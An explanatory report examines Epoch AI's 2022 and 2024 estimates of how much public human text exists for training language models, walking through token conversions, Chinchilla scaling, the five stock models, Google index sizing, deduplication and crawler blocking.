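# Epoch AI's 2022 and 2024 estimates of the stock of public human text

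## What Epoch AI set out to count

A large language model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it, mostly human writing from the public internet. Developers have improved these models largely by using more computation, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more text. Chip makers can build more factories, but people have written a limited amount of text and add to it slowly. Could the supply of human text limit the growth of language models?

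Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks and forecasts trends in AI, has published two estimates of the stock of human text available to train language models. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words and projected that models would exhaust it before 2026. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that models would exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

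The two answers come in different units and count different things, so the units come first.

### Tokens, words and the web

A token is a piece of text that a language model processes, such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before training. In English one token is about 0.8 words, because common tokenizers average about 4.4 characters per token on ordinary web pages, while the average word, with the space beside it, is 5.5 characters. At that rate 9 trillion words are about 11 trillion tokens, and 300 trillion tokens are about 240 trillion words.

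The rate varies with the material. Computer code and Chinese yield fewer characters per token than English prose. Even for English, Epoch AI often uses 0.75 words per token instead of 0.8 in its table of training tokens per parameter, but a difference of about 6% hardly matters for estimates that are uncertain by a factor of ten.

A stock is all the text of a given kind that exists at a given date. A dataset size is the amount of distinct text that developers use to train one model. Our World in Data (2026) gives the example of someone studying 100 different bird photographs, whose dataset size is 100 no matter how often they review them. Likewise, a model that makes four passes through one trillion tokens processes four trillion tokens but has a dataset size of one trillion. The largest datasets are still smaller than the stock. Epoch AI reports on its current trend page that the largest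 models use tens of trillions of words, while Common Crawl holds hundreds of trillions before filtering.

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied web pages into a free public archive since 2008. Most open training datasets start from this archive. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of it. Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month, and the October 2026 release contains 2.16 billion pages.

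Adding up the monthly crawls would overstate the amount of text, because the crawler returns to the same addresses. Nagel (2023), one of the organisation's engineers, reported in a set of slides titled *Common Crawl* that the archive held 240 billion page captures from only 70 billion distinct addresses by early 2023. The archive also covers only part of the web; Nagel described it as "sample crawls, not a comprehensive crawl".

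The indexed web is a wider category that includes every page search engines list. Epoch AI approximated it in 2024 with Google's index. The category excludes text that search engines cannot reach, such as private messages, email and posts behind a login. Nobody outside Google can download the index and count its words, so its size has to be estimated indirectly.

### Why more computation needs more text

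Researchers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications a chip performs. For a standard language model the total is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. A developer with a fixed budget C therefore faces a trade-off. A bigger model leaves less computation for text, and more text means a smaller model.

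Until 2022, most laboratories used their growing computing power mainly to train larger models. They were following a 2020 paper by Kaplan and others, which recommended that with ten times more computing power, a laboratory should make its model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times more text. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

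Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looked for the combination that gave the lowest prediction error at each budget. One of their three methods fitted the error, L, with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model could remove, since text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. If α and β are equal, the total is lowest for a given amount of compute C when N and D grow in the same proportion, each with the square root of C. The three methods gave results close to this, with the best dataset size growing as C to the power 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54.

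Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and used the same computing budget. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, where it scored more than seven percentage points higher.

Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters come to 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, the split between model size and text that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. Setting N = D/20 in the cost formula gives C = 6D²/20, and so

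D = √(20C/6)

For a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 85,000 times Chinchilla's, multiplying by 20 and dividing by six gives about 1.7 × 10²⁹, and the square root of that is about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected runs of this size in 2028 and identified them as the largest the stock could support under compute-optimal training. With a stock of exactly 300 trillion tokens, the formula gives a somewhat lower limit of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, but the two figures agree given how uncertain the stock is.

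The switch to the Chinchilla rule did a lot to make data look scarce. If compute budgets grow a hundredfold, the dataset grows tenfold under that rule, but only a little more than threefold under the 2020 advice.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text, treats the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as a calibration from real training runs, since it does not follow cleanly from the fitted coefficients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original analysis were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but the ratio stayed near 20 when they refitted the law under each of three readings of those counts. Data quality may affect the ratio more. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. For a projection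 over several powers of ten, the square-root scaling matters more than the exact ratio, since a ratio of 40 would raise the need for text by only about 40%.

The bigger problem is that developers often depart from Chinchilla's ratio on purpose. The ratio gives the best model for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, a practice known as overtraining. Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 3-70B at 214 tokens per parameter and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 248, both more than ten times the Chinchilla ratio. At a fixed training budget, a ratio ten times higher requires about 3.2 times as much text, because the amount of text grows with the square root of the ratio.

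### The exhaustion date

The exhaustion date is the year in which the largest training dataset reaches the size of the stock of text. The largest dataset starts far smaller than the stock but grows much faster.

The stock curve rises slowly because it depends on how many people are online and how much they write. Epoch AI's researchers projected the dataset curve in two ways. One extends the historical growth of datasets, which Epoch AI currently puts at 3.7 times a year. The other projects how much computation developers will have and converts it into tokens with the Chinchilla rule. The researchers used the second method because, as Villalobos and colleagues warned in 2022, past datasets grew during a decade of abnormally fast growth in computation, and simply extending that trend would probably mislead.

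Because datasets grow so quickly, the exhaustion date is not very sensitive to errors in the estimated stock. If datasets grow 3.7 times a year, a stock ten times larger delays exhaustion by only about 21 months. If computation instead quadrupled every year and developers followed the Chinchilla rule, datasets would only double annually, and the delay would be a little over three years. A badly wrong estimate of the stock can therefore still give a roughly right date, so a date that turns out right is weak evidence that the estimate was good.

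Villalobos and colleagues projected in 2024 that developers would use the full stock sooner if they overtrained their models, by 2027 with overtraining by a factor of five and by 2025 with a factor of 100.

Training does not use up text the way burning uses up oil, so several companies, and later generations of models, can train on the same page. "Exhaustion" here means that developers can no longer enlarge their datasets by adding more public human text. They could still enlarge their models while holding the dataset fixed, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated could deliver the equivalent of up to a hundredfold more compute-optimal scaling before the gains levelled off. The first projection, published in 2022, was not a forecast that progress would stop. It assumed unchanged trends and no major gains in data efficiency, assumptions the researchers themselves called "unrealistic". They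 put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of some Epoch AI staff.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Nobody can count all the world's text, so the estimates multiply quantities that researchers can bound, such as the number of documents and their average length. Each quantity is uncertain, and the final estimate has to reflect that uncertainty.

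Suppose a collection holds between 1 and 10 billion documents, and the average document has between 100 and 1,000 words. Multiplying the two low ends gives 0.1 trillion words, and multiplying the two high ends gives 10 trillion. That range is too wide, because the total would reach either end only if both guesses were wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies them and records the product, thousands of times over. The middle result is the median, and removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results leaves a 90% interval. If the two starting ranges are 90% intervals and their errors are unrelated, the median here is 1 trillion words and the interval runs from about 0.2 to 5 trillion.

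The example assumes log-normal ranges, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Errors then work as ratios, so the true value is as likely to be half the median as double it. This suits a quantity that cannot fall below zero and for which estimates could be several times too high or too low. It also puts the median well below the ordinary midpoint of the range. The 90% interval for the 2024 stock runs from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, which has an ordinary midpoint of 550 trillion. The midpoint in ratios, which is the square root of the two endpoints' product, is about 316 trillion, close to the published median of 300 trillion.

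Intervals with different percentages are not directly comparable. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so it is wider than a 90% interval for the same uncertainty. If the 2024 stock estimate followed an exact log-normal curve, its 95% interval would run from about 80 to 1,250 trillion tokens. The 2024 announcement gives a 90% interval for the stock and an 80% interval for the dates, 2026 to 2032. None of these intervals accounts for the chance that the model has the wrong structure, for instance because it counts the wrong kinds of text.

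### Two versions under one number

The first estimate came soon after the Chinchilla paper of March 2022. Later that year a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, argued in a post titled "chinchilla's wild implications" that training data would soon become the bottleneck for large language models. Epoch AI had been collecting records of dataset sizes and could quantify the claim. Its researchers released a preprint on both text and images in October 2022. On 10 November they published a summary on the institute's website, which named nostalgebraist's post as background.

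In June 2024 the same six researchers published a rewrite that dealt mainly with public human text and measured it with new methods. The International Conference on Machine Learning included it in its proceedings that July (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). Its title begins with *Position*, the prefix that the conference gives to papers arguing for a view.

The 2024 rewrite replaced the 2022 original on the preprint server arXiv under the same number. A citation to that number can therefore mean either version, and a reference dated 2022 may lead to the 2024 text. The forecast dates are also easy to confuse. In 2022, the researchers estimated median exhaustion dates in 2024 for high-quality text, with 90% intervals ending in 2025, so "2024" and "before 2026" both describe the first estimate. But 2026 is also the early end of the range in the second estimate.

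In April 2024, shortly before Epoch AI replaced its old projection, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index had carried Epoch AI's projection that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. The study's leader told Quach that companies would not really feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

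## The 2022 estimate: a small high-quality stock and a large low-quality one

In 2022, developers preferred to train language models on text that someone had already checked in some way. Villalobos and colleagues knew of no research on how well a larger amount of ordinary text could replace it, so they estimated two stocks. The low-quality stock was all general text, most of it written by internet users. The high-quality stock covered the kinds of text that developers were already choosing for their datasets. The researchers also estimated the stock of images, without dividing it by quality, and expected it to run out sometime between 2030 and 2060.

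The preference for checked text had some experimental support. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, combined 22 collections, many of them academic or professional, into an open dataset of about 890 gigabytes. Models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, performed better when trained on this dataset than on raw or filtered Common Crawl text. Part of the comparison used the Pile's own kinds of text, which favours models trained on them, but the Pile models also improved on outside tests. At Google, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, trained a classifier to recognise web pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen sites, then sampled pages according to their scores. They concluded that developers should not trade quality for quantity, even in very large models.

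Villalobos and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, so they counted text as high-quality if it came from a source with some filter for quality or usefulness. Peer reviewers filter scientific papers, and volunteer editors filter Wikipedia. One collection in the Pile consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to and other users upvoted. Nobody had tested how much text from each kind of source improved a model.

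### Five ways to count ordinary text

Villalobos and colleagues built five models of the low-quality stock, each from different evidence. The figures below are in trillions of words.

| Model | What it counts | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | Everything people say or write that a digital device processes | 146,000 | 34,100–428,000 |
| Internet users | Text that internet users produce | 2,010 | 647–6,280 |
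| Popular platforms | Tweets, blog posts and speech on YouTube, scaled up to the whole internet | 441 | 121–1,460 |
| Indexed websites | Pages that search engines list | 221 | 52–6,530 |
| Common Crawl | Text in the public archive | 96 | 45–284 |
| All five combined | | 741 | 69–71,300 |

For the internet-users model, the researchers multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and by the number of words an average user writes in a year, then added up the years. They took the population from United Nations projections and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share online, which rose from almost nothing in 1990 to more than 60% in 2022. They assumed that an average user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year. Five ten-word text messages a day come to about 18,000 words a year, and a professional writer can finish a 100,000-word book in half a year.

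The published results imply that people had spent about 64 billion user-years online by 2022, where one user-year is one person online for one year. If people wrote 10,000 words per user-year, the total would be 640 trillion words, and at 100,000 words per user-year it would be 6,400 trillion. The geometric mean of these two totals is about 2,000 trillion, the published median. The roughly 5.2 billion people online in 2022 would add about 8% to the total in a year, which also matches the published growth rate.

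Almost all the uncertainty in this model comes from the guess about how much people write. The researchers assumed that the amount per user stays constant. They tested the resulting growth curve on monthly Reddit submissions, and it fitted better than a plain exponential or S-curve. This supports the shape of the curve but is little evidence for the number of words. Their benchmark for how much people write also included private text messages, which a web crawler cannot collect.

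The recorded-speech model is even less certain. It assumes that each person speaks 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that devices capture between 0.5% and 50% of them, a hundredfold range. For the platforms model, the researchers added up a year of tweets, blog posts and YouTube speech, then assumed that these made up between 5% and 40% of the internet's text. The paper gives Twitter's output as 2 to 20 trillion words a year, but 500 million tweets a day at 10 to 50 words each comes to about 2 to 9 trillion. This error matters little compared with the eightfold uncertainty about the platforms' share.

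The indexed-websites model multiplies tens of billions of pages by 500 to 50,000 words per page. The upper figure for page length is hard to defend, because Gao and colleagues found that pages from Common Crawl in the Pile averaged 4.33 kibibytes, or almost 900 words at the conversion rate Villalobos and colleagues used elsewhere. Epoch AI replaced both the page count and the page length in 2024.

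The Common Crawl model is closest to the text that developers could download. Each monthly crawl contained 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed plain text, and about half of the web addresses in it were new. After decompression, the new text came to between 8 and 44 trillion words a year. But the archive is only a sample of the web, and the Mozilla Foundation (2024) found it unrepresentative, because the crawler favours sites that many other sites link to.

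### Why the range spans a factor of a thousand

The combined interval runs from 69 trillion to 71,300 trillion words. Most of the individual models give much narrower ranges, with a top end about 6 to 13 times the bottom end, but their medians differ by a factor of about 1,500. The combined range is therefore wide mainly because the models count different text. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the high end came from the two most theoretical models, which they trusted least.

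They also suggested interpreting the range by who could collect the text. About 100 trillion words were very likely within reach of a single rich company such as Google. All the major technology companies together might have about 1,000 trillion. A worldwide effort lasting several years might produce 10,000 trillion if it recorded every text message, phone call and video meeting. The researchers considered such recording far outside what the public would accept.

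This reading affects the estimate of when low-quality text would run out, because the median of 741 trillion words is much closer to what the whole industry might have than to what one company could use. If datasets kept growing at their historical rate, a developer limited to 100 trillion words would run out about four years sooner than one with 741 trillion.

### Books, papers and code

For high-quality text, the researchers estimated three kinds of material separately and then scaled up the total.

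Books came to between 0.62 and 1.8 trillion words, the equivalent of 6 to 18 million digitised books at 100,000 words each. The researchers averaged two estimates. For the first, they started with a million books published in 1996 and assumed 4% annual growth, which gives about 2.6 million new books a year by 2022 and a total of around 66 million. Between 2% and 20% of these might exist in digital form. A comment in the appendix on the publishing figure reads, "I don't trust this estimate." For the second, they counted digital books directly. Amazon offered 12 million e-books and the Internet Archive held 20 million, so the researchers put the total between 10 and 30 million.

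Scientific papers contained an estimated 0.6 to 1 trillion words. An earlier study had found 114 million English-language scientific articles on the web in 2014. The number of papers had grown by about half since, giving up to 170 million. The average paper has about 6,000 words.

The estimate for code was the least certain, at 0.32 to 4.2 trillion words. GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, archived 21 terabytes of public projects in 2020. Software Heritage, another archive, held 13 billion source files, or about 65 terabytes at 5 kilobytes each. Old versions make up much of a project's size, so the researchers counted about a quarter of each total as code. At 200 billion words per terabyte, this gives roughly 1 to 3.3 trillion words. The published range is wider, presumably because the amount of stored history varies so much between projects.

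Villalobos and colleagues then assumed that books, papers and code make up between 30% and 50% of a good dataset, with most of the rest coming from the web. If the three add up to 3.6 trillion words and supply 40% of the dataset, the whole dataset is 9 trillion words, which is the published median. The published 90% interval is 4.6 to 17 trillion. Combining the stated ranges as independent log-normals gives about 8 trillion, with an interval of roughly 4 to 17 trillion and most of the spread coming from code. The published inputs therefore reproduce the published estimate fairly well.

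### The web's fixed share

The 30% to 50% share came from three datasets: the Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the training data for Google's PaLM. Books made up about 15% of the Pile's training mix, papers 27% and code 8%, or about half in total. The version of MassiveText that DeepMind used for Chinchilla was 30% books and 4% code. Across the three datasets, about half of the text was scraped from websites where users write or select the content.

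The calculation can be written as

high-quality stock = (books + papers + code) / their share of a good dataset

The formula does not include the amount of good text on the web. Books, papers and code are assumed to make up 40% of the total, so each word of them adds 1.5 words of other text. The estimate would therefore stay at 9 trillion words even if the web held ten times as much good writing. If libraries digitised more old books, the estimate of good web text would also rise, although the web had not changed.

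If half of the 9 trillion words came from the web, the cap allowed only about 4.5 trillion words of high-quality web text, less than 5% of the text in the researchers' own model of Common Crawl.

The method would make sense if models needed books, papers and code in a fixed proportion, because books and papers would then run out first and extra web text would be of little use. But developers choose the proportions in a training mix, and these can differ greatly from the proportions of text available. Du and colleagues had 650 billion tokens of news and 143 billion tokens of filtered web pages, yet they gave the web pages 42% of the training mix and the news 2%. The Pile experiments showed that one varied mix beat Common Crawl text, but they did not show that a good dataset had to be half books, papers and code.

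In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues described their old assumption as "roughly an even mix" of web text and curated text, and dropped it after later work found that carefully filtered web text could match curated collections. That assumption was the weakest step in the 2022 calculation. If the counts of books and papers were each wrong by a factor of two, the answer would change much less than it would under a different assumption about the web.

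### Which languages the estimate covers

On their summary page, Villalobos and colleagues described the text estimate as covering English, but most of their models are not limited to English. The recorded-speech model includes the world's whole population, and the internet-users model includes everyone online. The platforms, indexed-websites and Common Crawl models have no language filter either, although the Common Crawl model uses a compression rate for English. Among the high-quality sources, only the count of papers starts from English documents. The low-quality figure is therefore better read as an estimate for all languages, and the stock of English text alone would be smaller.

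### When the text would run out

The researchers compared each stock with two projections of dataset size, one extending past growth and the other based on future computation. The table gives the median exhaustion dates in decimal years, with 90% intervals.

| Stock | Past growth continues | Based on computation |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55–2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
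| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |

The two projections give nearly the same date for high-quality text because they stay close in the first few years. They drift apart later, so their dates for low-quality text differ by eight years. The stocks grow too slowly to change these dates much. The researchers expected high-quality text to grow by 4% to 5% a year, in line with the world economy, because much of it comes from paid professionals. Low-quality text was growing by about 7% a year, and they expected this to slow to 1% by 2100 as fewer people were left to come online.

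The paper's wording is less precise than the table. For high-quality text, the abstract's "before 2026" is close to the late end of both intervals, and elsewhere Villalobos and colleagues gave "between 2023 and 2027". For low-quality text, the range is 2030 to 2050 in the abstract and 2030 to 2040 in the conclusion.

The paper's rounded figures also imply a somewhat later date than its table gives. The largest dataset in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and language datasets had been doubling every 15.8 months. At that rate, they would reach a slowly growing stock of 9 trillion words around the end of 2025, more than a year after the published median. "Before 2026" therefore summarizes the paper's inputs better than "2024".

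Training datasets passed 9 trillion words in 2024. According to a later update of *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion. At 0.8 words per token, these are about 12 and 14 trillion words, although such totals can include repeated text. Both fall between the 2022 estimate's median and the top of its interval. The largest datasets have since grown to tens of trillions of words, above the top of the interval. The forecast was roughly right about when datasets would reach 9 trillion words, but wrong that developers would then run short of suitable text.

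### The researchers' own doubts

Villalobos and colleagues listed many ways the projection could fail, nearly all of which would delay exhaustion. Models might learn more from the same amount of text, or computing power might grow more slowly than expected. A new scaling law might require less data, as the 2020 law had. Training on images and text together might let one kind of data make up for a shortage of the other. AI-generated text could make the stock almost unlimited, if it proved useful and affordable. Governments or large companies might pay for new data, such as recordings of what people do on their screens. Developers might find automatic ways to find good text in low-quality sources, which would undermine the split between the two stocks.

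These doubts explain why the researchers saw only a 20% chance that scaling, the growth in computation used for training, would slow significantly by 2040, even though they expected high-quality text to run out within a few years. Villalobos and colleagues argued that developers had never been short of unlabelled data, the raw text and images that models can learn from without human annotation. Developers therefore had little reason to use it efficiently, and easy improvements probably remained.

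The 20% figure is the geometric mean of the answers to the staff poll, not an output of the stock model. A geometric mean gives low answers more influence than an ordinary average does. For example, answers of 5% and 80% have a geometric mean of 20% and an ordinary average of 42.5%.

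## The 2024 estimate of all the text on the web

For the 2024 estimate, Epoch AI's researchers dropped the separate high-quality stock and counted all the text on the indexed web. They estimated this raw stock at 510 trillion tokens, then adjusted it for quality and repetition.

### From pages to tokens

Villalobos and colleagues calculated the raw stock as

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − y₀)

N is the number of distinct pages on the indexed web, B the average number of bytes of plain text on a page, and T the number of tokens per byte. The final factor projects the total from a base year y₀ to a later year y at a yearly growth rate g. One byte stores one English letter, so a page of 7,000 bytes has almost 1,300 words. For 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes, with one token per 4 bytes, the formula gives about 440 trillion tokens.

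The published median is higher, probably because the range for bytes per token is lopsided. The researchers' best guess was 4, with a 95% interval of 2 to 5. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Chinese poetry and mathematics exercises average about 2 characters per token. A simulation that draws from the whole range will centre below 4. The midpoint of the range, 3.5, gives 500 trillion tokens, and the geometric mean of its endpoints, about 3.2, gives 550 trillion.

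The 95% interval for the raw stock runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens. Most of this uncertainty comes from the number of pages, for which the top of the interval is 12 times the bottom. The ratio is 2.5 for bytes per token and 1.3 for page length.

The researchers took the page length from Common Crawl, where the average page grew from about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021. They chose a figure near the middle of that period; the 2021 figure would have raised the estimate by about 17%. Recent crawls fit the 2021 figure better. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 5.84 tebibytes of compressed plain text for 2.14 billion pages, or 3,000 bytes per page. Compression typically shrinks plain text by a factor of 2.5 to 3, so the average page has roughly 7,500 to 9,000 bytes uncompressed.

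A lot of that text is menus, cookie notices and other clutter. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), extracting all the text from the Portuguese pages gave about 100 billion tokens per crawl, while extracting only the main text gave 45 billion. In the appendix to the 2024 paper, a sample of 1,000 cleaned web pages averaged about 640 tokens each, whereas 7,000 bytes per page at 4 bytes per token would be 1,750. At 640 tokens per page, 250 billion pages would hold only 160 trillion tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because the cleaned sample had also lost its worst pages, and the later quality adjustment may remove some of the excess. Still, clutter could account for half the raw stock.

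### How to measure Google's index from outside

The researchers inferred the size of Google's index from search results, using a method that van den Bosch and others published in 2016. They first measured how often different words occur in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned English pages from Common Crawl. They picked 100 of these words, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from common to rare. For each word, they looked up how many results Google reported and used the word's frequency to estimate the total number of pages. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should have about 250 billion pages.

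The estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages, a mean of 330 billion, and 95% of them between 100 and 1,200 billion. The researchers used this full range as their interval, which was cautious because averaging 100 independent errors would give a much narrower one. To check whether changes in vocabulary could distort the result, they measured word frequencies in web samples from different years between 2013 and 2021, and found that the estimated size changed by less than 10%.

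A bigger problem is that Google's programming interface gives about twice as many results as its ordinary web page for the same search terms. Villalobos and colleagues used the programming interface, whereas the 2016 study had used the web page. With the lower counts, the index would have about 125 billion pages and the raw stock would fall to around 250 trillion tokens. This error would affect all 100 words equally, so averaging over more words wouldn't reduce it.

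The one piece of outside evidence comes from the American antitrust case against Google. In the trial transcript, *USA v Google* (2023), a lawyer asks a Google witness whether the index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. The witness didn't know the number, "but maybe". Zyppy's *How Many Pages Is Google’s Search Index Size?* identifies the witness as Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search. The evidence is weak because the witness didn't confirm the lawyer's number, but it favours the higher of Google's two counts. With 400 billion pages, the simple multiplication gives 700 trillion tokens.

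### A floor and a ceiling

Villalobos and colleagues made two other estimates, one for a part of the indexed web and one for a larger body of text that contains it. The figures are in trillions of tokens.

| Stock | Median | 95% interval | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 | Floor: text already in a public archive |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 | Main estimate |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 | Ceiling: adds closed platforms and private messages |

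Common Crawl covered 75 billion distinct addresses. At 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 130 trillion tokens. The paper also mentions 250 billion pages in Common Crawl, but that number includes repeat visits to the same addresses. It is easy to confuse with the estimate for Google's index.

The floor has risen since 2024. The number of new addresses per crawl ranged from 479 million in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) to 747 million in its *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). Twelve such crawls a year would add 6 to 9 billion addresses to the archive, or about 8% to 12% of its 2024 size. But the compressed text in a crawl fell by about a fifth between October 2025 and August 2026, from 7.38 to 5.84 tebibytes.

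To estimate an upper bound, the researchers again counted internet users, as they had in 2022, but replaced their guess about how much each person writes with statistics from large platforms. They estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then scaled this amount to the number of users in each earlier year and added up the years, which gave a total a little over ten times the 2024 amount. This is close to the result of the 2022 model, which gives about 2,900 trillion when converted to tokens and carried forward two years.

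The platform statistics are rough. Facebook's 3 billion users each write about one post and five comments a month, which the researchers estimated adds up to 100 trillion tokens over ten years. They divided each platform's text by its share of web traffic to estimate the total on all such platforms. This total was 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook's numbers but only 140 trillion using Reddit's. The geometric mean across four platforms was 760 trillion, which they expected to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

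Their figure for private messages contains a mistake. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. The researchers multiplied this by 0.8 to get 4.5 tokens per message, but they should have divided, which gives 7.1. The yearly total should therefore be about 260 trillion tokens instead of 165 trillion. The ceiling also seems to leave out email, because their separate estimate for unique emails is 625 trillion tokens a year, more than the top of their range for all uploads. The 3,100 trillion tokens is therefore a loose ceiling for the indexed web, and people type far more than that in total.

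### Why the index looks flat

The 2016 study found that the size of Google's index had fluctuated around a stable average for years. Over a similar period, the numbers of internet users and Wikipedia articles kept rising, and global internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016 alone. Villalobos and colleagues offered three explanations for this difference.

One is that old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive. Studies of link rot found that 2% to 16% of web links break each year. Some of the pages they pointed to have moved to new addresses, but others are gone for good.

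Google may also be holding its index at a fixed size to save money, dropping the least useful pages as better ones appear. The trial gives this explanation some support, since the number of documents in the index fell for a period, according to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*. If Google does cap its index, the size of the index is a poor measure of the web's growth, and the index leaves out pages that a developer could still crawl, mostly those Google considered least worth listing.

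The third explanation is that both Google and Common Crawl mainly cover the English-speaking world or the West, while most new internet users live elsewhere. The share of Common Crawl pages only in English fell slightly, from 39% in January 2019 to 36% in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). But a crawler that misses the growing parts of the web would also miss most of the shift away from English.

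The researchers settled on growth of 0% to 10% a year. If new pages have to replace the broken links, they must appear at around 10% a year. Faster growth would mean that the average user was creating more and more pages, but the number of tweets per Twitter user had been roughly constant. A few months later Epoch AI used 7% in a report on the limits to scaling, which would enlarge the stock by half by 2030. The choice of growth rate has little effect on the date when the stock runs out, because raising it from 10% to 20% for ten years would multiply the final stock by about 2.4, and training datasets had been growing by that factor every year.

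### Different addresses, same text

In the body of the same scaling report, Epoch AI wrote that the indexed web contains around 500 trillion tokens "after deduplication", meaning after repeated text is removed. The report's summary instead gives 500 trillion words, which would be about 625 trillion tokens. The correct unit is tokens, because that is what the formula counts. But the formula has no step that removes repeated text. It counts distinct pages, and two pages can carry the same news story or product description.

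Studies of Common Crawl have found a lot of such repetition. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, says that removing exact copies from 104 crawls eliminated 66% of the documents. Repeat visits to the same addresses could explain most of those copies, since the archive had more than three captures per address. A search for near-copies then removed 24% of the remaining documents, which is better evidence that different addresses carry nearly the same text.

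Single crawls are a better test because they contain fewer repeat visits. The Portuguese project removed 40% of the pages within each crawl as near-copies. *FLUX* (2026), a method for preparing training data, removed near-copies from two filtered crawls of late 2025, which cut them by about a third, from 602 billion tokens to 398 billion. Outside Common Crawl, *RefinedGAW* (2026) found that 31% of the web texts in a given crawl of German academic websites appeared more than once in that crawl.

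If between 24% and 40% of the text at distinct addresses is repeated, the 510 trillion tokens shrink to about 310 to 390 trillion. Google's index may need a smaller correction than Common Crawl, because a search engine gains little by listing the same text twice. The correction matters because the researchers next apply a usable share taken from studies of already deduplicated text.

### Is Common Crawl a fair sample?

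The estimate uses Common Crawl to represent the whole indexed web in page length and word frequencies. Language is the easiest way to check this. Villalobos and colleagues found that about 45% of Common Crawl's pages were in English, but they cited outside estimates of 59% and 20%. The English share affects the page count because the search method relies on an English collection. The researchers calculated that if the true share were 20%, the index would be 2.25 times larger, which would raise the raw stock to about 1,150 trillion tokens.

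Newer figures for English's share of the web are mostly close to half. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, almost unchanged from a year earlier. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that English accounted for 50.5% of the million websites that Chrome users visit most. They also found that a one-billion-token sample from Common Crawl had a similar mix of languages and topics to those sites, but with more German and less adult content.

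These figures suggest that 20% is too low for the part of the web that search engines and crawlers reach. They are weaker evidence about the rest, because the most visited sites in Google's browser may have the same Western bias as Google's index. Any correction for language would raise the count, unlike the corrections for clutter and repetition, which lower it.

### Blocked crawlers and AI-written pages

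Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a robots.txt file. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the top million sites asked Common Crawl's crawler to stay away in 2025, while only 4% asked Google's. Blocking therefore barely affects the size of Google's index, but it reduces how much of it AI developers can collect.

The blocked sites include many that developers would especially want. About a third of news outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, including 55% of those rated highly for factual reporting. More than 20% of the older text in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, came from pages that now block Common Crawl. Developers can still use the copies in older crawls, so blocking mainly slows the growth of the available stock.

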